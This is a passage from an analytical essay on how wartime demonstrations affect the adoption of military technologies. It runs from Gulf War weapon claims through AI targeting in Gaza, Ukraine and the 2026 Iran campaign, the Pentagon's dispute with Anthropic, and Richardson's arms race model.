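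Legislators had some warning before the vote, since Postol had testified to a House committee in April 1991 and the Army had cut its figure to 69 per cent in May. But the hearing that discredited the early claims came five months after the vote. The increase did not last long. In May 1993 Les Aspin, by then Secretary of Defense, replaced the SDI office with a new one and gave priority to defending troops and allies against shorter-range missiles.

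### Overstated, but still a success

Makers of weapons other than the Patriot also exaggerated. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) compared claims about the air campaign with strike records, damage reports and interviews with more than 100 pilots. The Air Force and Lockheed, which built the F-117 stealth bomber, had reported that 80 per cent of its bombs hit their targets. GAO estimated that a planned strike had a 41 to 60 per cent chance of hitting. Bad weather and other problems often kept the F-117 from dropping its bombs, and about a third of the reported hits lacked support or conflicted with other records. Texas Instruments had advertised its laser-guided bomb as "one target, one bomb", but every target in GAO's sample received at least two, and the average was four. The 98 per cent success rate reported for the Tomahawk cruise missile was only the share that launched properly.

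The F-117 came home undamaged from every mission in the 1991 Gulf War, but that record doesn't show whether stealth made a difference. The aircraft flew only at night and at medium altitude, where Iraqi defences were weakest. The A-10, a slow and much cheaper aircraft, flew at least as many night strikes and also suffered no damage at night.

These claims affected purchases. GAO notes that the Pentagon's main post-war review of its forces, in 1993, cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs when it recommended what to buy. *GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial in the Air Force Association's Air & Space Forces Magazine, accused GAO of implying that advanced weapons were no better than cheap ones. The criticism had some merit, because GAO's data could not support a ranking of aircraft any better than Lockheed's could. Intelligence officers had assessed damage at only 357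 of 862 strategic targets, and several types of aircraft often bombed the same one. GAO itself called the F-117's accuracy highly effective and agreed that guided bombs needed far fewer attempts against small targets. The demonstration correctly showed that the new weapons improved bombing but gave a wrong impression of how much, which matters to anyone deciding how many bombs to buy.

### The tank after 1973

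Observers can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate reports. On 8 October 1973, two days after Egypt crossed the Suez Canal, Israeli tanks counter-attacked with little infantry or artillery support. Egyptian infantry stopped them with rocket-propelled grenades and the Sagger, a Soviet missile that its operator steered through a trailing wire. Many commentators concluded that a cheap missile had made the tank obsolete.

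The Sagger missile had defeated tanks that fought alone, but it had a weakness that better tactics could exploit. It flew at about 120 metres a second, so the operator had to guide it for some 25 seconds to hit a target 3 kilometres away. During that time, shells and machine-gun fire could kill him or at least spoil his aim. Within days Israeli crews were using more of both, and post-war studies generally attributed most of Israel's tank losses to other weapons, mainly Egyptian and Syrian tanks.

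Armies responded to the war, but they did not give up tanks. Four months before the fighting, the US Army had signed development contracts for what became the M1 Abrams, and it continued the programme. It also rewrote its field manual in 1976 to stress that tanks, infantry and artillery must fight together. The missile's success led to better armour and tactics and to more missiles. A government that had scrapped its tanks in 1974 would have missed these developments.

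### Share prices before evidence

On 7 May 2025 India attacked targets in Pakistan, and the two air forces fought. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft, including three French-built Rafales, and credited its Chinese-made J-10C fighters. Shares in Chengdu Aircraft, which makes the J-10C, rose by as much as 18 per cent that day (Profit, *Chengdu Aircraft shares surge after Pakistan claims downing of Indian Rafale jets*, 2025). By 12 May they were up 63 per cent on the week, while shares in Dassault, which makes the Rafale, had fallen about 3 per cent (ProPakistani, *Stock Price of JF-17, J-10C Maker Up 63%*, 2025). On 13 May, after a ceasefire, Chengdu's shares fell by around 9 per cent (Business Today, 2025).

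Investors had bought before anyone could check the claims, which India denied. American officials told Reuters that Pakistan had brought down at least two Indian jets, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan's use of Chinese weapons against India 'gamechanger'* (2025), and at the end of May India's most senior officer admitted losing aircraft without saying how many. India's air force chief later claimed to have shot down about a dozen Pakistani aircraft, offering no evidence, while Pakistan denied losing any and raised its own claim to six Indian aircraft, as Sen (2025) reported for Bloomberg. So the J-10C probably shot down at least one Rafale, but how many aircraft each side lost is still in dispute. Many analysts also think that the Chinese long-range missile it carried, and the radar aircraft that guided the pilots, mattered as much as the fighter.

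Sales of the J-10 moved more slowly than share prices. Arthur (2025), in *Bangladesh air force gets nod to spend billions on multirole fighters*, reports that Bangladesh's government approved spending on new fighters in October 2025, when only China and Pakistan flew the J-10. The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin (2026), in *又一国锁定歼10，西方战机定义的天空正在被改写*, reports that in August 2026 an adviser to Bangladesh's prime minister gave the destruction of a Rafale as a reason to buy the J-10. The adviser also said that the J-10 was much cheaper than European fighters, and Bangladesh already relied on Chinese submarines and tanks. Press reports put the budget at $2.2 billion for 20 aircraft, but the two governments had not begun formal negotiations.

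Uzbekistan confirmed in September 2026 that it had bought the J-10, becoming the aircraft's second foreign operator (Ruberry, 2026, *Uzbekistan confirms purchase of Chinese J-10 fighter jets*). The confirmation does not show when Uzbekistan chose the aircraft, or whether the 2025 fighting between Pakistan and India affected the choice. In *Chinese fighter jet maker's sales surge following Pakistan-India conflict* (2026), the Pakistani newspaper The News presented a 15.8 per cent rise in Chengdu's 2025 revenue as a result of the conflict. But fighters take years to order and build, so most of that revenue must have come from contracts that Chengdu already had.

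### A lesson seen and not taken

When Russia and Japan fought in Manchuria in 1904 and 1905, Britain, Germany, France, the United States and other countries sent dozens of officers to watch. They saw much of what would kill millions of soldiers a decade later, including trenches, barbed wire, machine guns, and artillery that fired from out of sight, directed by telephone. Japan suffered nearly 60,000 casualties taking the fortress of Port Arthur. The two armies lost about 160,000 men in three weeks at the battle of Mukden in early 1905.

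Foreign observers described the fighting in the Russo-Japanese War in detail. Popular histories say that Ian Hamilton, the senior British officer with the Japanese, remarked that cavalry facing entrenched machine guns could do nothing useful except cook rice for the infantry. Yet the British cavalry manual of 1907 still included the claim that the rifle could not replace the effect of a charge with cold steel, and in 1913 the French army adopted regulations that committed it to attack in almost any circumstances.

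The British military historian Michael Howard explained this in his essay *Men against Fire* (1984). European officers saw the firepower and the casualties in the Russo-Japanese War, but they also saw that Japan attacked and won. They concluded that infantry with high morale could still take a defended position if their generals accepted the losses. The war fitted that conclusion as well as the one that seems obvious today. Officers who distrusted the evidence could add that Manchuria was remote and had poor railways, and that European armies would do better. Jervis's point that people fit new information to what they already believe applies to these officers, as it does to the Austrian officers who saw the needle-gun.

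The armies did buy the equipment. By 1914 British and German infantry both had about two machine guns for each battalion, but their generals still expected to win by attacking quickly. At sea, the Japanese destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima in May 1905, and supporters of HMS *Dreadnought*, the new British battleship armed almost entirely with heavy guns, cited the battle in its favour. But a British committee had already worked on the design that January.

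### Turning points and the cases nobody lists

Writers usually compile lists of wartime turning points by starting with technologies that everyone now uses and looking back for the battle that made them famous. This produces selection bias, because whether a case enters the sample depends on the outcome under study. In an invented example, 100 military technologies reach the same stage of development, and 40 of them then have a conspicuous success in battle.

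| | Widely adopted within 20 years | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous success in battle | 12 | 28 |
| No such success | 18 | 42 |

Armed forces adopted 30 per cent of the technologies in each row, so success in battle made no difference to adoption. But a book about turning points would contain only the 12 technologies in the first cell, all of which succeeded in battle before they became common. Its readers would reasonably conclude that battles matter a great deal, and they would need all four numbers in the table to find out whether that is true.

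The public has forgotten many combat successes that led to nothing, including that of the reconnaissance drones the US Air Force abandoned after Vietnam. In September 1943 a German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* with radio-guided bombs, killing more than 1,200 men. That was a far greater loss than the *Eilat*, yet few people cite it as a turning point, and Western navies did not make guided anti-ship missiles a standard weapon until the 1970s. If they had done so in the 1950s, the *Roma* might now be as famous as the *Eilat*.

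Bias also enters before the battle, because a weapon can succeed in combat only if someone has already paid to develop it. The weapons that get a chance to impress people therefore tend to be those with powerful supporters. *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs* (Tomes, 2004) quotes Admiral Bill Owens, who dated the systems that won the Gulf War to the late 1970s and the 1980s. They seemed to appear suddenly in 1991 because the public first saw them then. Some would have spread without the war, so anyone who starts counting in 1991 will wrongly attribute all of their spread to it.

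To build a fair sample, a researcher could list every new type of weapon first used in a war above a certain size since 1900, including those that failed and those whose results are still disputed, such as the Patriot. For each one, the researcher would record what legislators, attachés and newspapers said at the time, before anyone knew how the technology would turn out. The comparison group would be technologies at a similar stage and cost that were not used in the war, such as radar before 1939 and the Tomahawk before 1991, both of which won support before being used in combat.

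The outcome would also need to be measured at fixed dates, for example by comparing spending and use five and fifteen years later with prewar plans. Otherwise, a researcher could wait until any technology succeeds and then credit an earlier battle. Ideally, the person judging how impressive each event was would not know what happened next, though that would be hard to arrange for anything as famous as Hiroshima. The sample would probably contain a few dozen events, several of them from the same war, with the same budget and enemy. That is enough to detect a large effect of combat on adoption but not a small one.

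## Have AI systems already had their battlefield demonstration?

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 was a wartime demonstration of AI, because officials publicised what the software had done and many outsiders took it as evidence of AI's worth. It is much less clear that the campaign was a turning point. Before the bombing began on 28 February, the Pentagon had already put its main AI targeting system into its regional commands, more than doubled the system's contract ceiling and ordered the whole department to adopt AI faster. Israel and Ukraine had already been using AI in combat for years.

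Most of the AI in these wars is decision-support software, which sorts information and suggests options, such as targets, to the people who decide. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. Decision-support software is harder to judge, because a successful strike also depends on the analysts, the pilot and the bomb.

### Targeting systems in Gaza

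Israel's army was advertising its AI before the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Officers called the eleven days of fighting there in May 2021 the first AI war. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, later told an interviewer that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 a day, half of which Israel attacked. In early November 2023 the army announced that its targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets in about four weeks of war. The division's tools included the Gospel, software that recommends buildings and other structures to attack.

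Most public information about another system, Lavender, comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants, and marked up to 37,000 men as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. A reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers also said the army had checked several hundred cases and found about a tenth of them wrong. If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked some 3,700 people. The army denied keeping a list of people to attack. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

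Lavender's errors account for only some of the civilian deaths. The same officers said commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and often bombed men at home with their families. Those families would have died even if Lavender had made no mistakes.

There is little sign that the war in Gaza has led other countries to buy Israel's AI targeting systems. Israel reported record arms exports of about $14.8 billion for 2024, but nearly half of that was missiles, rockets and air defences, and neither of its AI targeting systems, the Gospel and Lavender, has a known foreign buyer. In public debate, Gaza has served mostly as a warning about AI targeting. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that news of AI targeting in Iran quickly drew comparisons with Gaza.

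### Guidance and battle management in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use AI to guide drones and to interpret drone and satellite imagery. The pilot of an FPV drone flies it until the target appears on camera, then marks the target on the screen. Guidance software steers the drone for the rest of the flight, tracking the marked shape from one video frame to the next. This helps because the radio link is weakest near the target, where jammers are close and the drone drops too low for its signal to travel well.

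Kateryna Bondar, an analyst who studied Ukrainian units for CSIS, estimated in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. If a plain drone cost $500 and a guided one $600 (invented prices), each hit would cost about $3,300 at a 15 per cent hit rate and $800 at 75 per cent. An army would then want the software on every drone, yet by Bondar's count only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-guided. Shortages partly explain why it bought so few, but her estimate probably also describes skilled crews in good conditions. Ukraine's own figures for 2025 imply that it was still using three or four FPV drones for each hit.

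Outsiders have still paid for the technology. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits.

Ukraine's forces use a shared digital map called Delta for battle management. The Defence Ministry says that image-recognition software linked to Delta finds about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. The ministry has not said how many of these detections are false or duplicates.

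Ukraine also uses software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022. According to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), the software combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors that used to sit in dozens of separate systems, so commanders no longer wait hours or days for a full picture. In May 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said that partners could train their AI on data from a real war while Ukraine got new systems sooner. Both sides therefore have a reason to praise the results, and neither has published measurements that outsiders could use to check them. AI has also spread gradually over four years of war, so there is no single day after which foreign officials could be expected to change their minds.

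### How Maven builds a target list

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Google helped develop software to spot objects in the footage, but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. Commanders now use the resulting product, the Maven Smart System.

Maven Smart System first collects data and places it on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources by 2024, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted communications. Computer-vision models trained on labelled pictures then scan the images for things like missile launchers and draw a yellow box around each one. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.

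According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), users can then build a list of targets by asking for a category, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and have the software rank the entries by strategic importance. The Pentagon has not published the ranking criteria. For each target, the software also proposes aircraft or other units that could strike it and compares them by distance, fuel and travel time. An officer chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen. The system then reviews the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

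Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The best evidence of the saving comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But officers told Bloomberg in early 2024 that Maven correctly identified a tank only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for a person, and that its rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. The models have surely improved since, and tanks are easier to identify in Iran's deserts than in snow, but the Pentagon has released no comparable figures for 2026.

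### What Claude and Grok did

Large language models reached Maven later than the vision models. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. CSIS reports that language models let analysts ask questions about the data in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action.

Accounts of Claude's part in the Iran campaign differ. A person familiar with its use told CBS News (*How the military is using AI in war*) that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still ran the targeting. But Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets. Both could be true if Claude helped to rank a list of objects that other software had found. Press reports also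 say Claude was used in the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but give too little detail to judge what it contributed.

The claim about Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes from a lawsuit that the civil rights organisation NAACP brought over air pollution from gas turbines at an xAI data centre. The Pentagon wanted the judge to dismiss the case. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*, Stanley swore in a statement that Grok had helped American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He was arguing that the data centre was vital to national security, which gave him a reason to stress Grok's importance. His statement is also hard to reconcile with CBS News's report in March that Claude was the only large model then working on the Pentagon's classified systems.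 Grok may have been added to those systems during the campaign, or it may have done supporting work on other networks.

### What the numbers count

Stanley and the White House both put the campaign's total at about 13,000 targets in 38 days. Not all the figures in circulation measure the same thing.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours | CSIS | Targets struck with Maven's help |
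| About 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Kane and Chaudhry | Targets generated and ranked |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | Stanley's court statement | Targets struck with Grok's help |
| 13,000 in 38 days | Stanley; the White House | Targets struck |

If forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, they averaged about 320 a day after that. Campaigns normally start fast because armed forces prepare target lists in peacetime. The first day's speed may therefore be due as much to years of planning against Iran, and to the number of aircraft and missiles in the region, as to software that finds new targets quickly.

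Estimates of the improvement vary just as widely. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry call it more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the United States had no such system. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS says computer vision made targeting ten times as fast and language models made it five times faster again, which would be a combined fiftyfold gain. Strikes increased by far less than that, so these multiples probably describe individual steps in the targeting process.

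A count of targets measures output, so it would be the same if half of the buildings had been empty or if Iran had already moved the launchers. The White House listed more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, which leaves more than 8,000 targets in other categories. The Pentagon has not published damage assessments that outsiders could check, and, as with the Patriot in 1991, the people reporting the success were also running the system.

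The figure of 20 billion tokens a day is even weaker evidence of results. A token is a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports a Pentagon spokesperson's statement that use reached about 20 billion at one point, so the figure is a peak. Peak use had risen by 4,425 per cent, which implies an earlier peak of roughly 440 million. Breaking Defense puts a heavy individual user at up to 250,000 tokens a day, so the peak equals the use of 80,000 people at that upper limit. Staff plainly used the tools a great deal, but a useless summary can use as many tokens as a good one, and the Pentagon declined to give examples of what staff produced with the tools.

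Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that AI had cut days of analysis to hours. But he said that traditional manufacturers had supplied 98 per cent of the weapons, and that the United States could have fought the war without AI, though less well.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. American officials told the New York Times that a preliminary investigation had found the United States responsible. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school.

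It is not known whether AI contributed to the strike. Officials blamed human error, and CBS News could not verify whether Claude had played a part. RUSI thinks AI tools almost certainly handled the target at some stage, but it attributes the strike to old data and careless checking. It adds that cuts to the offices responsible for preventing civilian harm probably made things worse. If analysts had put the building on a target list long before the war, they had months to find the mistake, so the speed of the software is a poor explanation.

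Even so, the strike shows a weakness in the Pentagon's main assurance. Stanley told an audience in May that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes, but this works only when the person has another source of information. An officer who checks a recommendation against the same outdated map the machine used will approve it.

Time is the other constraint. If a cell of 20 people, like the one in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, worked 12-hour shifts and had to check 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time, with no breaks. The real number of reviewers is secret and probably much larger. But critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, and hurried reviewers are more prone to it.

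Supporters often treat the speed as evidence that the decisions were sound. CSIS writes that Maven can accelerate targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but it gives no error rates. Critics also lack good figures. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which language models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. That benchmark dates from 2025 and tests recall, whereas analysts mostly ask Maven's models about documents the models have been given. A more useful figure would be the share of approved targets that were misidentified, which only the Pentagon could calculate.

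### What the Pentagon had decided before the campaign

The order of events is the best test of whether the campaign changed American policy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Palantir wins a five-year Maven contract worth up to $480 million |
| May 2025 | The Pentagon raises the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion |
| September 2025 | The Marine Corps buys a Maven licence for the whole service |
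| 9 January 2026 | The Pentagon issues its AI strategy |
| 28 February 2026 | The campaign against Iran begins |
| 9 March 2026 | Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg orders that Maven become a programme of record, with its own place in the budget |
| 1 May 2026 | The Pentagon clears eight companies to supply AI on classified networks |
| 5 June 2026 | President Trump signs a memorandum on AI in national security |

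The Defense Department raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract nine months before the war. DefenseScoop's *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* (2025) reports that, according to officials, regional commands were already using Maven more and demand was expected to keep growing. A ceiling only permits spending, and an Army official said at the time that no purchases had yet been decided. The Marine Corps then made a firm purchase, which it announced in *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025).

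Under the Pentagon's January strategy (Department of War, 2026), the newest models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. This rule came seven weeks before the first strike of the Iran campaign, though many accounts treat it as a lesson of that campaign. Hegseth also wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls only for models to be available "without delay" and never mentions the campaign, although Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month deadline to it as well.

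Officials credit the war with spreading Maven. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 since the campaign (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). But Maven was growing at least as fast before January. It had just over 20,000 users in May 2025, so the number grew about two and a half times in the eight months to January 2026. At that rate, it would have reached 125,000 by September. The figures are round and may not count users in the same way, and growth usually slows as a system reaches the people who most want it. The war may therefore have kept the number rising when it would otherwise have levelled off, but it does not seem to have made Maven spread faster than before.

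Use of ordinary AI tools grew much faster, for reasons that had little to do with combat. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, reports that the number of staff using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, about 43 per cent of the workforce. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the example of a report to Congress that took 5 hours to draft instead of 200. The January strategy had ordered managers to give AI to three million personnel.

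The campaign more plausibly influenced the decision of 9 March. Feinberg signed the order in the second week of the war, and programme-of-record status is meant to bring stable funding. But he justified the order by the need for a joint command system, which the Pentagon has been trying to build since 2019, and staff had probably begun drafting the order before the war. The war may still have made the order easier to sign.

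### The dispute with Anthropic

The decision to clear eight companies had more to do with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic than with events in Iran. Anthropic's contract, signed in July 2025, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In the January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

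The Pentagon kept using Claude in Iran during those six months because it had no replacement ready. Michael said that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that connecting others to classified networks took a lot of work. On 1 May the department cleared SpaceX, which now owns xAI, along with OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several had already been working with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced that its agreement also ruled out autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

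The courts have split over the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply-chain-risk label issued under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

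The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August, but the removal ran late because so many systems contained it. In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Korean journalist Jeong (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

Claude was part of the most publicised use of AI in war, but its maker still lost the Pentagon as a customer within eight months. The June memorandum reflects the dispute more clearly than the campaign. It criticises dependence on single vendors and requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable or secretly change a system the armed forces rely on. Replacing Claude also took effort that the Pentagon could have put into testing. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate models has not kept up with its longer list of suppliers, and that it missed its July deadline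 for the first demonstrations of the strategy's main projects.

### The money

Maven's budget could yet provide the strongest evidence of a turning point. The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on the command software programme in fiscal year 2025 and $240 million in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). It requested more than $2 billion for 2027, over eight times the 2026 figure, and plans to request at least $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. A lasting increase would meet the definition of a turning point if the war caused it, but the documents attribute the increase to Maven's new status as a programme of record. Estimating how much the war added would require the Pentagon's forecast for 2027 from before February, which has not come to light.

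Congress had not granted the money by early December, when the government was still running on stopgap funding. Other AI funding looks even less certain. The 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, but $46 billion of that is mandatory funding for government-controlled computing centres. That $46 billion, like most of the $54.6 billion drone request, depends on a reconciliation bill that senior appropriators do not expect to pass. Computing power is already a bottleneck, and Mazol said in September that the Pentagon cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data.

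In the short run the war may have left less money for AI software. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) explains that commands mostly buy such software from their operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for fuel, training and repairs, and that the fighting had drained those accounts. In June the White House requested $87.6 billion in emergency funding, including $21 billion to replace munitions but nothing set aside for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey acknowledges an interest in the issue, since his company sells planning software to the armed forces.

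Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* that on 4 August Feinberg ordered officials to find up to $243.9 million in new money for Palantir's services through March 2027. Feinberg's reason was that Palantir was helping the Pentagon and its contractors understand delays in producing critical munitions. He did not cite Maven or the strikes on Iran.

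## Could a visible AI success set off a race between states?

An arms race is a build-up in which each side raises its military effort in response to the other's. Two countries that both buy AI because they find it useful are not racing, however fast their spending grows. A visible AI success could start a race by making governments react more strongly to what their rivals do, but there is little sign so far that the 2026 campaign against Iran has had this effect. Chinese officers studied the campaign closely and mostly concluded that their existing plans were right. European governments were already rearming because of Russia.

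### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was there. As Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains, Richardson treated each country's military effort as the result of three pressures. The rival's effort pushes it up, the burden of the country's own effort pushes it down, and a constant "grievance" adds to it whatever the rival does. For two countries that behave alike, the equations are:

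change in A's effort = k × B's effort − a × A's effort + g

change in B's effort = k × A's effort − a × B's effort + g

Here k measures how strongly a country reacts to its rival's effort, a measures how heavily its own effort burdens it, and g measures its grievance. Effort can stand for yearly military spending. If a is 0.5, k is 0.3 and g is 1, both countries settle at an effort of 5, because the upward pressure (0.3 × 5 + 1) equals the downward pressure (0.5 × 5). In general, they settle at g / (a − k).

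Now suppose that one country's AI performs spectacularly in a war and that both governments become more nervous, which raises k. Starting from 5 and moving in yearly steps, the model gives these invented results:

| k after the event | Where both settle | Effort after 1 year | Effort after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (no change) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | Nowhere | 6 | 15 |
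| 0.6 | Nowhere | 6.5 | 28.9 |

Raising k from 0.3 to 0.4 doubles the level at which the countries' spending settles. At 0.5, the reaction to the rival cancels the burden, and the grievance adds 1 every year without end. Above 0.5, growth speeds up. The rows barely differ after one year, so nobody could tell from spending in late 2026 whether the Iran campaign had started a race that would level off or one that would keep growing.

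One nervous country is not always enough to set off a race. If A's k rises to 0.4 while B's stays at 0.3, A's spending settles at about 6.9 and B's at about 6.2. B spends more than before even though its attitude has not changed.

The event could also change g or a. Raising g by a third, perhaps because the war gave a country a new reason for hostility, moves the resting level only from 5 to 6.7. If a success makes voters and legislators more willing to pay for weapons, a falls. A drop from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the resting level to 10 for both countries, even if neither fears the other more than before. Spending totals alone therefore can't show that fear of a rival caused an increase.

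Richardson called his equations a description of what people would do "if they did not stop to think", but governments sometimes do. They also run out of money, so economists usually add national income to the equations. Spending may also grow for reasons that the model omits, whether domestic, such as pressure from manufacturers, or because both countries fear a third. Smith points out that these causes can produce the same steep curve as an arms race. Spending also measures what a country puts into its forces rather than what they can do.

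Richardson tested the model on the two alliances that fought the First World War. He took the rapid growth of their military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support, but noted that other wars had no arms race before them. Later studies found limited evidence of such stable relationships. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The model is more useful for identifying what a demonstration would have to change to set off a race than for predicting spending.

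### Why AI might feed a race

Horowitz's theory implies that AI should spread quickly, because much of it comes from commercial products. Robert Grossman, a data scientist, and Emily Goldman, a strategist at the US National Security Agency, write in *From Data to Victory* (2026) that smaller specialised models found some of the same serious software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos model did that spring. A country without the newest model may therefore be able to do much of what the leader can. Hardware also spreads, even under sanctions. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Russia's Lancet attack drone carries smuggled Nvidia processors for autonomous targeting. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for about $300 a drone.

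When states can copy a technology quickly, a race is easier to join, but it may also be less frightening because the first user's lead should be short. A government that expects to catch up within a year has less reason to panic than one whose rival has the only aircraft carriers in the region.

The stronger reason to expect a race is that governments can't see how good a rival's software is. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, discussed this in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. A government can count another country's aircraft, ships and tanks and decide against a war it would probably lose, but it can't learn whose drone-swarming algorithm is better without fighting.

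In Richardson's model, a country reacts to what it believes its rival is doing. If both countries in the example overestimated each other by a third, a k of 0.3 would have the same effect as a k of 0.4, and they would settle at 10 instead of 5. A publicised success could cause such an overestimate, especially when, as in Iran, the owner releases the number of targets but keeps the error rates secret. A poorly informed government can also underestimate its rival, which would slow the race but could make a war more likely.

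In April 2026 the *New York Times* headlined a report on military AI "Mutually Automated Destruction", echoing the Cold War's "mutually assured destruction". One important difference is that the Americans and Soviets could photograph each other's missile silos from space.

Scharre worries more about a race in speed than a race in spending. In financial markets, trading programs act within milliseconds, so firms that relied on people could not compete in some kinds of trading. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how the United States would respond if rivals handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly. Some Chinese writing gives reason to take the question seriously. Ruzic describes two articles by Wang Ronghui, published in 2023 and 2025 in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Wang proposed a "dissipative warfare" that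 would sow disorder in an enemy's military, political and economic systems. In Ruzic's reading, it would exploit the time that Western forces spend on human review and certification. Both articles appeared before the Iran campaign.

But Scharre expects the shift to fighting at machine speed to take decades. Since the 1980s, automated defences have been able to shoot down incoming missiles without a human decision, and armed forces have seldom used them that way in combat.

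### Buying AI and using it

Scharre thinks the United States and China are in an adoption competition over military AI, not an arms race. He says the advantage goes to the organisation that works out how to use the technology, and notes that AI took only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget.

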